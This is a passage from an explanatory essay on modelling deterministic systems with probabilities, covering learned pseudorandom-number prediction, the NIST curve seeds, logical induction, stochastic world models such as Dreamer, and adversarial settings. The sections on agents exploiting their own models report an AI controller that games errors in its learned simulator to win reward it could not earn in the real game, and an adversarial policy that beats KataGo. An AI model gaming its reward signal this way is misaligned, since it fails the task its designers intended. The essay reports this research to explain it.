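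The short sequence above shows the weakness they exploit. When its numbers are written in binary, the last digit repeats every two steps, the second-to-last every four, and so on. A network that looks back eight places can copy the last three digits, so it has only one left to work out. Tao and colleagues found that their networks' accuracy jumped at the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th numbers, and so on, where each of these shortcuts becomes available.

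Permuted congruential generators hide this pattern. They run a linear congruential generator but scramble its state before each output by shifting, rotating, combining, and dropping binary digits. One of them is the default generator in NumPy, a widely used library for scientific computing. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained networks with up to about 50 million parameters on these generators, with moduli from 2¹⁴ to 2²².

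The networks learned to predict sequences with values of *a* and *c* not used in training. Published attacks on these generators assume that the attacker knows *a* and *m*. Another test used a simpler type of generator, which outputs only the leading digits of its state, with a modulus of 2¹⁶. A network given only one binary digit per number still predicted the 256th digit correctly 95% of the time. For moduli of 2²⁰ and above, training failed within the available budget unless it began with easier examples from smaller moduli.

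A network needed about ½√*m* earlier numbers to predict the next one with more than 90% accuracy, where *m* is the modulus. That is 128 numbers for a modulus of 2¹⁶ and 1,024 for 2²². For plain linear congruential generators, the number needed grows only as the fourth root of *m*.

NumPy's default generator has a modulus of 2¹²⁸. If the square-root law held that far, a network would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ numbers, which would take nearly 300 years to read at a billion a second. But this extrapolates a long way from 2²², and the law depends on the accuracy required. Tao and Barkeshli report that the number of examples needed to beat guessing by a fixed factor grows only as about the cube root of the modulus. This method therefore poses little threat to NumPy's users, but that doesn't rule out the existence of an efficient one.

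For a plain linear congruential generator with a known modulus, a handful of numbers is usually enough to calculate the next one from the differences between them, however large the modulus is. If a transformer still cannot predict the next number after fifty examples, that shows only that this transformer, with this training, should use probabilities.

### Seeds from a clock

Even a strong generator offers little protection if an observer can guess the seed. Suppose a program takes its seed from the clock, in whole seconds, and an observer knows the hour in which it started, which leaves 3,600 possible seeds. About half of them will make the next bit a 1, so forecasts of one half would still be calibrated over many such programs. But an observer who runs the program with all 3,600 seeds can rule out about half of the remaining ones after each bit. About fifteen bits will usually identify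 the seed, and the observer can then predict every later bit with certainty.

In October 2026, an AI model solved a well-known puzzle of this kind. ECDSA, a standard for digital signatures, uses elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST published in 2000. Its designers obtained several of these curves by feeding 160-bit seeds into a scrambling function. The seeds came from the National Security Agency, which didn't explain them, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to produce curves with a secret weakness. The best available account was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made them from a joke about giving himself and a colleague a raise. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) instead attributes the seeds to timestamps.

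Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, explains how the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves were generated, a method he checked by programming it himself. Somebody gave the current time in seconds to drand48, a standard linear congruential generator with modulus 2⁴⁸, and took its output 20 bytes at a time. Each block was a candidate seed, and the program rejected those that led to unsuitable curves. The seed of the curve P-192, for example, is the 139th block after a start at 14:45:34 UTC on 18 May 1997.

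A random 160-bit seed would have 2¹⁶⁰ possible values, but Valsorda estimates that someone free to pick any second in 1997 or 1998, and any of the first sixteen suitable candidates after it, would have had about 2³⁰ options. The best-known proposal for how the NSA might have hidden a weakness requires about 2⁷⁰ options, so the discovery rules it out. Nobody has explained why about half of the suitable candidates never appeared in the standard. The discovery doesn't weaken the signatures, because the seeds were always public.

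The search is small for anyone who knows what to look for. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so checking the first 139 blocks for each second takes fewer than nine billion comparisons, which an ordinary computer can make in about an hour. The seeds went unexplained for a quarter of a century mainly because people were looking for an English sentence. An observer can thus have enough data and computing power to predict a program but still lack the right hypothesis about it. No theorem about generators measures this kind of ignorance, which can end suddenly.

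### Calculations nobody has finished

Someone who knows a program and its seed has all the information relevant to predicting the output, but may not have time to run the program. Ordinary probability theory is little help because it requires any statement that follows logically from what one already knows to have a probability of 1. An agent that obeyed this rule would have to finish every calculation before giving a probability for its result.

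*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) proposed a weaker requirement, expressed in terms of a market. On each day *n*, every statement φ in a formal mathematical language has a price P*ₙ*(φ) between 0 and 1, which serves as its probability. A share in φ pays 1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover gradually adds to a public list of proved statements.

A trader is a program that decides on each day *n* what to buy and sell at the current prices, and its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. A trader's shares have a possible value under each assignment of true and false that is consistent with the proofs so far. The trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses are bounded while its possible gains grow without limit. A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved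 that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one, though it is far too slow to use.

One of their theorems concerns statements whose truth looks random. Take a list φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on that a program can write out efficiently, where the theorem prover eventually settles every statement. Let *tᵢ* be 1 if φ*ᵢ* is true and 0 if it is false. A weighting assigns each statement a number *wᵢ* from 0 to 1, with an infinite total, and represents a way of choosing which statements to bet on. The list is pseudorandom with frequency *p* if

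Σ*wᵢtᵢ* / Σ*wᵢ* → *p*

for every weighting that an efficient program can calculate from the market's prices. In other words, no efficient method of selection finds a group of statements that are true more or less often than *p* in the long run. The theorem is that a logical inductor's prices then satisfy

P*ₙ*(φ*ₙ*) → *p*.

"Logical Induction" uses the example of digits of π at positions too remote to calculate in time. If no efficient method can predict which of these digits are sevens, the probability that a logical inductor assigns to "this digit is a seven" must approach 1/10.

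Rule 30, started from a single 1 in an endless row of zeros, provides another example. Let φ*ₙ* be the statement that the same cell holds a 1 after 2ⁿ steps. Direct simulation takes about 4ⁿ updates, which is soon more than any trader can perform. If the statements are pseudorandom with frequency one half, the prices approach one half. If φ*ₙ* instead concerned step *n*, simulation would take only about *n*² updates, so traders could work out the answers, and the prices would have to approach 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones.

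The theorem holds because a trader could profit from a persistent error in the prices. If the price of φ*ₙ* kept falling below *p* − ε, a trader could buy a share each time it did. Pseudorandomness ensures that about a fraction *p* of these shares eventually pay out, so the trader gains at least ε per share on average. By waiting for old bets to settle before making many new ones, the trader can keep its possible losses bounded while its winnings grow without limit. That would be exploitation, so the price can't keep falling below *p* − ε.

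The theorem justifies a probability of one half without relying on a hidden seed, measurement error or physical chance. It does assume that the list is pseudorandom, and proving this for a particular program is usually as hard as proving that a particular cipher is secure. The theorem also applies only in the limit. If a logical inductor's prices on the first million days were replaced with arbitrary numbers, it would still be a logical inductor.

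An agent with a deadline must therefore also rely on evidence. It can run rule 30 for the first ten thousand steps, count the ones, and try a few methods of predicting them. If all the methods fail, one half is a sensible probability for a one at step 2¹⁰⁰, although the agent has to assume that the steps it has time to compute resemble the steps it doesn't.

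## What do AI systems gain from stochastic models of deterministic environments?

An agent that plays a computer game can rarely read the game's code or its seed. To plan ahead, it usually has to learn a world model from what it sees. Many of the most successful learned models are stochastic, even for deterministic games and simulations.

### A forecast that is never right

In the Atari game Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. A single frame shows where the ball is but not which way it is moving. Suppose that one step later the ball will be one unit further right (+1) or one unit further left (−1), and that both happen equally often after frames like this one. A model that has to name a single position *c* has an average squared error of

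½(1 − *c*)² + ½(−1 − *c*)² = 1 + *c*².

The best choice is *c* = 0, which predicts that the ball will stay where it is, although it never does. Always predicting +1 is right half the time, but it doubles the average squared error. Similarly, a model trained to minimise squared error pixel by pixel draws a half-bright ball in both places, so an agent that plans from this picture prepares for neither possible future.

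### How Dreamer draws one future at a time

The Dreamer agents, developed mainly at Google DeepMind, avoid the compromise by picking one possible future at random. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025) describes Dreamer 3, which learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

Its world model keeps two kinds of information. The recurrent state *h* is a list of numbers that a network calculates, without any randomness, from everything that has happened so far. The latent variable *z* is a short code for the current frame, made of several slots that each take one of a fixed set of values. ("Latent" means that the model uses the quantity internally and nobody observes it directly.) Suppose that one slot has come to stand for the ball's direction. An imagined step then works like this:

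1. The network calculates *h* from the previous *h*, the previous *z* and the agent's last action.
2. A predictor uses *h* to give probabilities for the values of *z*, here one half for "left" and one half for "right".
3. The program draws a value at random, say "left".
4. Other networks use *h* and *z* to predict the reward and whether the game continues. They can also draw the frame, which now shows a sharp ball on the left.

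The model feeds the drawn value into the next *h*, so the ball can keep moving left for the rest of the imagined game. Another run may draw "right" and keep that direction. If the model drew a direction independently at each step, the ball would jitter.

During training, the model also receives the real frame, and an encoder works out which *z* fits it. If the encoder puts all its probability on one value, the predictor's penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the predictor gave that value. Always predicting one half gives a penalty of 0.69 each time. Always giving "left" a probability of 99.5%, the most Dreamer allows for a slot with two values, gives an average penalty of 2.65, because the prediction is badly wrong half of the time. Training therefore pushes the probabilities towards the frequencies, but only roughly, because Dreamer ignores the penalty whenever it is below 1.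 It does this so that the model doesn't make its codes easy to predict by leaving out information. If the ball's direction were the only uncertain thing, any probability between 0.37 and 0.63 would go uncorrected.

The cap of 99.5% exists because Dreamer 3 mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into its probabilities. Hafner and colleagues added this to prevent sudden spikes in the training loss. As a result, Dreamer 3 would use a stochastic model even for a deterministic game whose whole state it could see, for a reason unrelated to the game.

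The agent learns to act from imagined sequences of 16 steps, each of which samples only one outcome per step. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) suggests that this may limit how many possibilities the agent explores. Wong's alternative tracks many latent states in parallel and keeps mutually exclusive futures separate.

Dreamer 4 replaces the slots with continuous numbers and makes each new frame out of noise. It is the subject of Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. The ball shows how the method works if the whole frame is a single number, +1 or −1. In training, the program mixes the true number with random noise to get

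*x* = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × truth,

where τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise), and the network has to guess the truth from *x*. If the noise follows a standard bell curve, the guess with the least squared error is tanh(*τx*/(1 − τ)²). At τ = 0 this is 0 whatever *x* is, so from pure noise the network can do no better than the useless average. Dreamer 4 gives such cases little weight in training for this reason.

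To produce a frame, the program starts from fresh noise and moves towards the network's current guess in four steps. In the example, it covers a quarter of the distance, then a third of what remains, then half, then all of it. A start at 0.5 goes to 0.375, 0.305, 0.425 and finally 1.00, and a start at −0.5 ends at −1.00. Half of the noise values are positive, so half of the imagined balls go right. Minimising squared error does no harm here, because the sign of the noise already determines which future the frame will show. The steps are deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the starting noise.

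Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after training only on recorded play. Obtaining them takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

### What the agent cannot see

There are three common reasons to model a deterministic environment stochastically: the agent may not see the whole state, the dynamics may be chaotic, or the agent may learn to exploit the model's mistakes. People often conflate these reasons because random latent variables can help with all three. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018), which introduced PlaNet, states in one caption that a purely deterministic model cannot capture several futures and is easy for a planner to exploit. These are separate problems, because an agent that saw the whole state would face only one future but could still exploit its model.

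Hidden state explains the ball in Pong. A formula in Barsainyan, Lim and Liu (2025), in *STORI*, separates it from real randomness. Let *o* be what the agent sees, *a* its action, *s* the true state and *s*′ the next one. Then

Var(*s*′ | *o*, *a*) = E[Var(*s*′ | *s*, *a*)] + Var(E[*s*′ | *s*, *a*]),

where the outer average and the outer variance run over the states that fit what the agent sees. In a deterministic environment the first term is zero, because the exact state and the action fix what comes next. All of the variance comes from not knowing which state the environment is in. For the ball it is 0 + 1.

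Observing for longer solves this problem. Two consecutive frames show which way the ball is moving, just as two labels revealed the exact state of the four-state cycle in the first section. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) therefore says that a world model has to infer something like a belief about the hidden state from the history of observations and actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) presents Dreamer's combination of random latent states and a record of the past as an answer to this problem.

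Learned models still have difficulty predicting deterministic environments in practice. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three models: Dreamer 3; TD-MPC2, which learns to predict rewards without reconstructing the image; and LeWM, which learns only to predict its own codes. The tests used simple simulated machines with deterministic dynamics, including CartPole, in which a cart has to swing a pole upright and balance it. Each model received a recorded series of actions and predicted the resulting codes without further observations. The paper then compared these predictions with the codes the model produced from the actual observations, scoring perfect agreement as 100%.

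When LeWM received the exact positions and velocities in CartPole, it scored 99.9% after 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. Error growth in the cart and pole's own dynamics therefore can't explain why models do worse from images over the same period. TD-MPC2 scored 97.4% after ten steps with exact states but only 29.6% with images. Its main difficulty was velocity, which a single image doesn't show. Supplying the true velocities at the start raised its score to 80.8%. Doing the same for Dreamer 3 didn't improve its score, perhaps because the velocities reached its encoder but not its predictor.

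LeWM could fail even when no information was missing. The researchers also gave it the exact state, scrambled with a reversible formula. It still solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two. A learner of limited power may therefore need probabilities even for something that its input, in principle, fully determines.

### Running the same rule many times

The future of a chaotic system also depends on digits of its state that are too fine for the agent's instruments to measure. Two frames are enough to show a ball's direction, but measuring a chaotic system more precisely by a given factor extends the prediction horizon by only a fixed amount.

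A forecaster can deal with this by running a deterministic rule many times, from different starting states that all fit the measurement. The collection of runs is called an ensemble, and weather services forecast in this way with models of the atmosphere. Lorenz's temperature equation from the earlier sections is a convenient small example. Suppose a thermometer reads 10 degrees but could be wrong by 0.2:

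| Day | Start at 9.8 | Start at 9.9 | Start at 10.0 | Start at 10.1 | Start at 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 6.4 | 7.8 |
| 6 | 26.8 | 29.7 | 29.6 | 26.5 | 21.2 |
| 8 | 28.3 | 5.1 | 6.5 | 29.0 | 17.0 |

None of these runs contains any randomness. Together they approximate how a probability density changes over time, because the share of runs in a given range estimates the probability of that range. On day 6 all five are above 20 degrees, so a forecast of warm weather looks safe even though the exact temperature is uncertain. By day 8 the runs cover most of the temperature scale. A forecaster with only the middle run would predict 6.5 degrees and have no warning that 29 was just as plausible. A real ensemble needs more than five runs to estimate probabilities well.

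The average of an ensemble is also a better point forecast than a single run. Far enough ahead, a run from a slightly wrong temperature and the true trajectory are like independent draws from the equation's physical measure, which has a mean of 15 degrees and a variance of 112.5. The difference between two independent draws has twice that variance, so the typical (root-mean-square) error of a single run is 15 degrees. The average of a large ensemble is close to 15 degrees, and its typical error is 10.6 degrees. For any mixing system, the error of a single run past the prediction horizon is √2 times that of the ensemble average.

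But the average has the same defect as the motionless ball. Temperatures within a degree of 15 occur on 4% of days, while temperatures within a degree of either end of the scale occur on 23%. Someone protecting plants from frost needs to know how many runs were cold, which the average doesn't show. A score based only on squared error will therefore favour forecasts of weather that seldom occurs.

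A learned model is useful in an ensemble only if it makes small differences grow at the right rate. In the temperature equation, an error doubles every day on average, so it grows by a factor of 256 in eight days. If a learned model multiplied the error by only √2 a day, the factor would be 16, and the runs would stay close together for too long. Each run might look realistic, but the ensemble would greatly underestimate the uncertainty.

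Growing prediction errors matter less when the agent can observe its environment more often. In a further test on CartPole, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider let the agent plan with the true simulator and added errors only to its estimate of the state. These errors grew along each prediction until the prediction score collapsed, yet the agent could still earn a high reward. It replanned at every step, so it corrected its course before the later part of any prediction mattered.

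### When the agent exploits its own model

An agent that trains inside a learned model gets its rewards from the model, so it will tend to find any mistake in the model that leads to high rewards. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, encountered this problem in an early experiment with a game based on *Doom*. In the game, monsters throw fireballs at the player, and the score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100.

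Their model gave a probability density for the next frame's code. They trained a controller entirely inside this model and then moved it to the real game. In early attempts, the controller learned movements that kept the model's monsters from firing or extinguished fireballs as they began to form, but these movements did not have the same effects in the real game.

Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was a setting called the temperature, which makes the model's draws more random when it is higher:

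| Temperature | Score inside the model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the lowest temperature, the controller played almost perfectly inside the model, but in the real game it did slightly worse than random play, which scores 210. With little randomness, a trick that works once in the model works nearly every time. More randomness makes the trick unreliable, so the controller has to learn to dodge.

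This justification has little to do with getting the probabilities right. A temperature of 1 uses the model's own probabilities, and the best result came from making them more random. Scores at both settings varied by more than 500 from game to game, so the gap between 868 and 1,092 is less certain than the jump from about 200. Too much randomness lowered the score, as the last row shows. The right amount depends on how wrong the model is and how hard the agent searches for its mistakes, so the real game's frequencies don't determine it.

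More recent results suggest that random latent variables don't offer much protection by themselves. Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, reproduced five agents with learned world models and then froze the models. They trained a new policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, from scratch inside each frozen model and tested it in the real game. Pong scores run from −21 to 21:

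| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Dreamer 3 and STORM both use random latent variables, and their new policies lost almost every point. Each result comes from a single training run, but the new policies also did worse than the originals on most of a standard set of 26 Atari games: 23 for Dreamer 3 and all 26 for STORM.

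When another player's actions drove the frozen models, balls vanished or reversed direction in mid-air, and paddles failed to respond. Drawing at random between left and right does not help if the ball is missing from the model's prediction. Lu and colleagues improved four of the five models by giving extra weight in training to the few pixels that make up the ball. When models were trained on the same recorded games, this weighting raised the score of DIAMOND's new policy from −9.6 to −1.0, which is still far from winning.

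Lu and colleagues suggest that the original agents succeeded because they kept returning to the real game. Each round of real play would have corrected the model in the situations the current policy was reaching, so the model only had to be accurate near those situations and for a short time. They tested this idea by freezing the model partway through training, which hurt Dreamer 3 and DIAMOND but not Simulus.

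Dreamer 4 learned without returning to the game, and it had other safeguards besides randomness. Its imagined games start from recorded situations, and its training penalises the policy for straying far from the behaviour it learned from the recordings. Both safeguards keep the agent in situations that the recordings cover.

### The agent that memorised Atari

An agent can also exploit the determinism of the real environment. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe and Kroening, 2021) explains that the state of an Atari game consists of 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers. On the original console, some games varied between plays because they used the player's reaction time to seed their random numbers. In the Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers use to test agents on these games, every game originally began in the same state, and the same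 actions always led to the same result.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute, which took advantage of determinism. It stored every sequence of actions and frames it had tried in a tree, together with the rewards, and replayed the best one, occasionally trying a random action to find a better sequence. It needed to try each sequence only once, because a repeat would have given the same result. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games, although it learned nothing about how to act in new situations.

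Machado and colleagues then introduced *sticky actions*. At each time step, the emulator ignores the agent's new choice with probability 0.25 and repeats the previous action. A new action therefore starts on time with probability 0.75. If a memorised sequence changes action a hundred times, it runs exactly as planned about once in three trillion attempts. The researchers compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the screen, after 50 million frames of play:

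| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

DQN's scores hardly changed, because it could detect that something had gone wrong and respond. Some earlier remedies varied only the start of the game, for example by having the agent do nothing for a random number of frames. Programs like the Brute can still do well under those rules, since everything after the start remains deterministic.

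The Brute's strategy was sensible for its environment. In Space Invaders it scored twice as much as DQN, and a stochastic model would have given it no advantage. But the strategy relies on restarting in exactly the same state, which few other environments allow. Sticky actions make Atari a better test for agents that will have to work elsewhere.

Giacobbe and Kroening used the same determinism more productively, to prevent unsafe actions. They listed 43 properties that a safe player should have, such as not letting a gun overheat, and found that all the agents they tested violated 24 of them. Their method runs the emulator a few steps ahead and blocks any action that could lead to a violation. Looking three steps ahead was enough to fix all the violations they considered simple. They didn't need to learn a model because they had an exact copy of the environment and only looked a short way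 ahead.

Sticky actions have become a common setting, though not a universal one. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, used them to test Dreamer 3 on 57 Atari games. Two years later, Barsainyan and colleagues still described the most widely used benchmarks as deterministic or nearly so. They also argued that an agent that copes with sticky actions may fail when the uncertainty is of another kind. Their benchmark, STORI, modifies four Atari games to cover several types:

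| Type | Source of uncertainty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The agent reads the game's state from memory |
| 1 | The agent's actions are unreliable | Sticky actions |
| 2.1 | Random events | In Breakout, the ball sometimes bounces off a block without breaking it |
| 2.2 | The rules change over time | The game gets harder as the agent advances |
| 3.1 | The agent has to work out the state from pictures | The ordinary Atari screen |
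| 3.2 | Part of the state is missing | Part of the screen is covered |

Types 3.1 and 3.2 can occur in a fully deterministic game, and so can type 2.2 if the change follows a fixed schedule. The list does not include chaos as a separate type.

Barsainyan and colleagues trained Dreamer 3 and STORM on these games. In Breakout, random events cut performance to 15% of its normal level. Both models also predicted far too narrow a range of outcomes. They underestimated the variance by about 240 times as much with random events as in the ordinary game. A model with random latent variables can therefore still be badly overconfident, so its probabilities need checking against observed frequencies.

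Hiding information did not always hurt performance. Dreamer 3 did slightly better at Boxing when the score and clock were covered, presumably because it had less to predict. When most of the right half of the ring was hidden, the agents learned to keep their opponents in view, which reduced their uncertainty in a way that improving the model's probabilities could not have.

### Does a good player need a good model?

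The frozen Pong models show that an agent can play well with a poor model. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found the same in their simple machines, where Dreamer 3 and TD-MPC2 earned high rewards even though their predictions were soon wrong. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, prediction quality on a task had no detectable relation to reward. When the researchers removed the parts of TD-MPC2 trained on rewards and let it plan with its predictions alone, the image-based version did much worse on two of the three machines, because those parts had been making up for the bad predictions.

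A theorem in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) seems to suggest the opposite. It shows that anyone can recover an environment's probabilities from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent. Suppose an action leads to a certain state with unknown probability *p*. The agent may choose between two goals for 100 tries of the action, which are to reach that state at most *k* times or to reach it more than *k* times. A good agent picks the likelier goal, and its first move reveals its choice. The value of *k* at which its preference switches is therefore close to 100*p*.

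The method works even if the agent chooses partly at random, as long as its chance of success is always more than half of the best possible. Let *n* be the number of tries, and let δ be the largest fraction by which the agent falls short of the best possible chance. The error in the estimate of *p* is then at most

√(2*p*(1 − *p*)*L*/*n*) + 2*L*/(3*n*) + 1/*n*, where *L* = ln(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)).

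For 100 tries and an agent that falls short by at most 10%, the error is at most 0.074 if *p* is 0.3. If the environment is deterministic and the agent sees its whole state, *p* is 0 or 1, so the first term is zero and the error is at most 0.015.

The theorem and the experiments are compatible because the theorem assumes an agent that does well at an enormous number of goals, including odd ones such as reaching a state at most 30 times out of 100, while TD-MPC2 only had to balance poles and perform similar tasks. A high score in one game is therefore weak evidence that an agent's world model is accurate. Giving the agent unfamiliar goals in the same environment would be a better test, since habits that were enough for the original task would no longer help.

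## Why do the probabilities fail against an adversary?

A world model can give accurate probabilities in ordinary play and still fail once somebody chooses the environment's state to defeat it. An environment is adversarial if another party picks its states or rules based on what the agent predicts or does. Such an environment can remain deterministic, with the same dynamics and strike ratios, but the argument's assumption about the density over starting states no longer holds.

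### How fine the control has to be

As an earlier section showed, a random error of one band width is enough to spoil the aim of a trickster who always tries for red. An operator with a steadier hand gets very different results:

| Standard deviation of the error | Share of red |
|---|---|
| One band (0.005 turns per second) | 50.5% |
| Half a band | 69% |
| A quarter of a band | 95% |

The operator with the steadiest hand can produce any share of red between 5% and 95% by aiming at red on some spins and black on others. The wheel, its friction and its strike ratio of one half are the same in every row.

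A forecaster can cope with an operator who always favours red, because a few hundred spins will reveal the habit. An operator who responds to the forecaster's bets is more dangerous. Suppose the forecaster bets on red and black equally often, and an operator with perfect control always picks a speed that makes the other colour come up. Red still comes up on half of the spins, and the speeds can be spread evenly between 1.8 and 2.2 turns per second, but the forecaster loses every bet.

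### Smooth overall, jagged given the prediction

Chaos makes this easier for the opponent. In the doubling map, the *n*th reading is the *n*th binary digit of the starting number. Adding or subtracting 2⁻ⁿ flips that digit and leaves the others unchanged. The tenth digit of 0.3 is 1, and subtracting 1/1,024 turns it into 0. A change of about a billionth is enough to flip the thirtieth digit.

Suppose an agent predicts the *n*th reading by tossing a fair coin, and an opponent sees the prediction before setting the starting number. The opponent draws a number uniformly and flips its *n*th digit if that digit agrees with the prediction. Every prediction is then wrong. The starting numbers are still exactly uniformly distributed, because the *n*th digit is always the opposite of a fair coin toss and the opponent leaves the other digits unchanged. A statistician who studied only the starting numbers,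 or only the readings, would find nothing unusual.

The trick is visible only when the rounds are sorted by the agent's prediction. In the rounds where the agent predicted 1, every starting number has a 0 in the *n*th place, so the density of these numbers has 2ⁿ⁻¹ separate spikes. The density for the other rounds fills the gaps, so the average of the two is flat.

The density must therefore be smooth *given whatever the agent's prediction depends on*. Let *I* stand for all of that: the agent's measurements, its memory and any random numbers it uses. If *V*ᵢ is the total variation of the density of speeds among spins with the same information *I*, the bound for the roulette wheel becomes

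|P(red | *I*) − ½| ≤ *wV*ᵢ/2.

If every *V*ᵢ is small, the overall density is also smooth, because the total variation of an average can't exceed the largest total variation among the curves being averaged. But a smooth overall density does not guarantee that every *V*ᵢ is small.

An opponent needs information about the agent's prediction and control over the state on a scale finer than the bands to break this condition. The same dependence can also arise when the state is fixed and somebody chooses the question to suit it, as the adversary of Barrett and colleagues did by turning each magnet to suit a particle's position.

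### When the casino is the one being predicted

At a casino, the gambler can be the adversary, because casinos traditionally accept bets until some time after the ball is in motion, so a bet can depend on how fast the ball is moving. Small and Tse (2012), in *Predicting the outcome of roulette*, review the attempts to exploit this and add their own. A random bet on a single-zero wheel has an expected return of −2.7%, but Thorp claimed +15% on tilted wheels, and +44% with a pocket-sized computer. A tilt of 0.2 degrees is enough, because it stops the ball from leaving the rim over a large part of the circle. Thorp judged that about a third of Las Vegas wheels were tilted that much.

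On the level wheel that Small and Tse studied, the ball leaves the rim when it slows to a certain speed, the same on every spin, so someone who times a few laps can calculate when and where it will leave. Errors in this calculation grow only in proportion to the measurement errors, or at worst to their squares. Timing the laps by hand, Small and Tse picked the correct half of the wheel on 13 of 22 spins, an expected return of 2 × 13/22 − 1, or +18%. This is weak evidence, because random bets on 18 of the 37 pockets would win at least 13 times out of 22 about 22% of the time. Over 700 spins measured with a camera above the wheel, the ball landed in the predicted pocket more often than chance would explain. But 30 of the 37 pockets showed no clear departure from chance, because the ball's last bounces destroy most of the information.

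The casino's model stays calibrated, because each pocket still comes up about once in 37 spins. The casino loses only because a pocket comes up more often than that on the spins when the gambler bets on it. It could restore the usual frequency on those spins by closing the betting before the croupier releases the ball.

### Holding a chaotic system in place

In 1990 the physicists Edward Ott, Celso Grebogi and James Yorke showed how to hold a chaotic system near a chosen regular motion by making small adjustments to one of its settings. Lorenz's temperature equation, which turns one day's temperature *m* into 4*m*(1 − *m*/30) the next day, is an example of such a system. A temperature of exactly 22.5 degrees would stay the same forever, but if it starts *e* degrees too high, the next day's will be about 2*e* degrees too low.

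Suppose a controller can slightly change the multiplier 4. Near 22.5 degrees, raising it by δ raises the next day's temperature by about 5.6δ. The controller waits until the temperature comes within 0.1 degrees of 22.5, which occurs on about one day in 200, and then picks the δ that cancels the error, which is always less than 1% of the multiplier. The controller can then keep the temperature within a degree of 22.5 every day, compared with 5% of days without control.

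Such small adjustments suffice because the chaotic motion eventually brings the state close to the target. An opponent could use them too, holding the temperature at 22.5 only when the agent had forecast something else. The physical measure would be an excellent guide until the opponent intervened.

### Losing at Go to a weak player

Go has no hidden state and no measurement error, so an opponent that beats a strong Go program must exploit something else. A program such as KataGo estimates the probability of winning from each position with a neural network trained by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent specifically to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although human amateurs can beat it. It usually wins by luring KataGo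 into forming a ring of stones that KataGo wrongly considers safe.

The opponent looks ahead by using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The positions it reaches therefore depend on KataGo's errors, unlike the positions in KataGo's training. This example fits the smoothness argument less exactly than the wheel does, since no one has written down a density of Go positions and checked that it is smooth. In both cases, though, frequencies from ordinary play are no longer a reliable guide once the opponent chooses states by taking the agent's predictions into account.

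Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each time training new opponents against the defended program:

| Defence | Games won by a new opponent |
|---|---|
| Practising positions from the original attack | 92% |
| Nine rounds of alternately training attacker and defender | 90% |
| Replacing the type of neural network | 78% |

The new opponents for the first two defences needed only 8% and 26% as much computing as the defended programs. Letting a program search further before each move helped somewhat, but the final opponent from the nine rounds still won 42% of its games at the deepest search setting. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any *fixed* attack takes little computing. A fixed attack, like the operator who always favours red, produces unusual states that don't change in response to what the program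 has learned.

### An opponent who can work out the forecast

These cases raise the question of what a forecaster can guarantee with no assumptions about the source of the outcomes. Researchers usually study it as a game about the weather. On each day a forecaster announces a probability of rain, and an opponent decides whether it rains. The calibration error after *T* days is

*K* = Σ (*n*(*d*)/*T*) |*a*(*d*) − *d*|,

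where *n*(*d*) is the number of days with forecast *d* and *a*(*d*) is the share of those days on which it rained.

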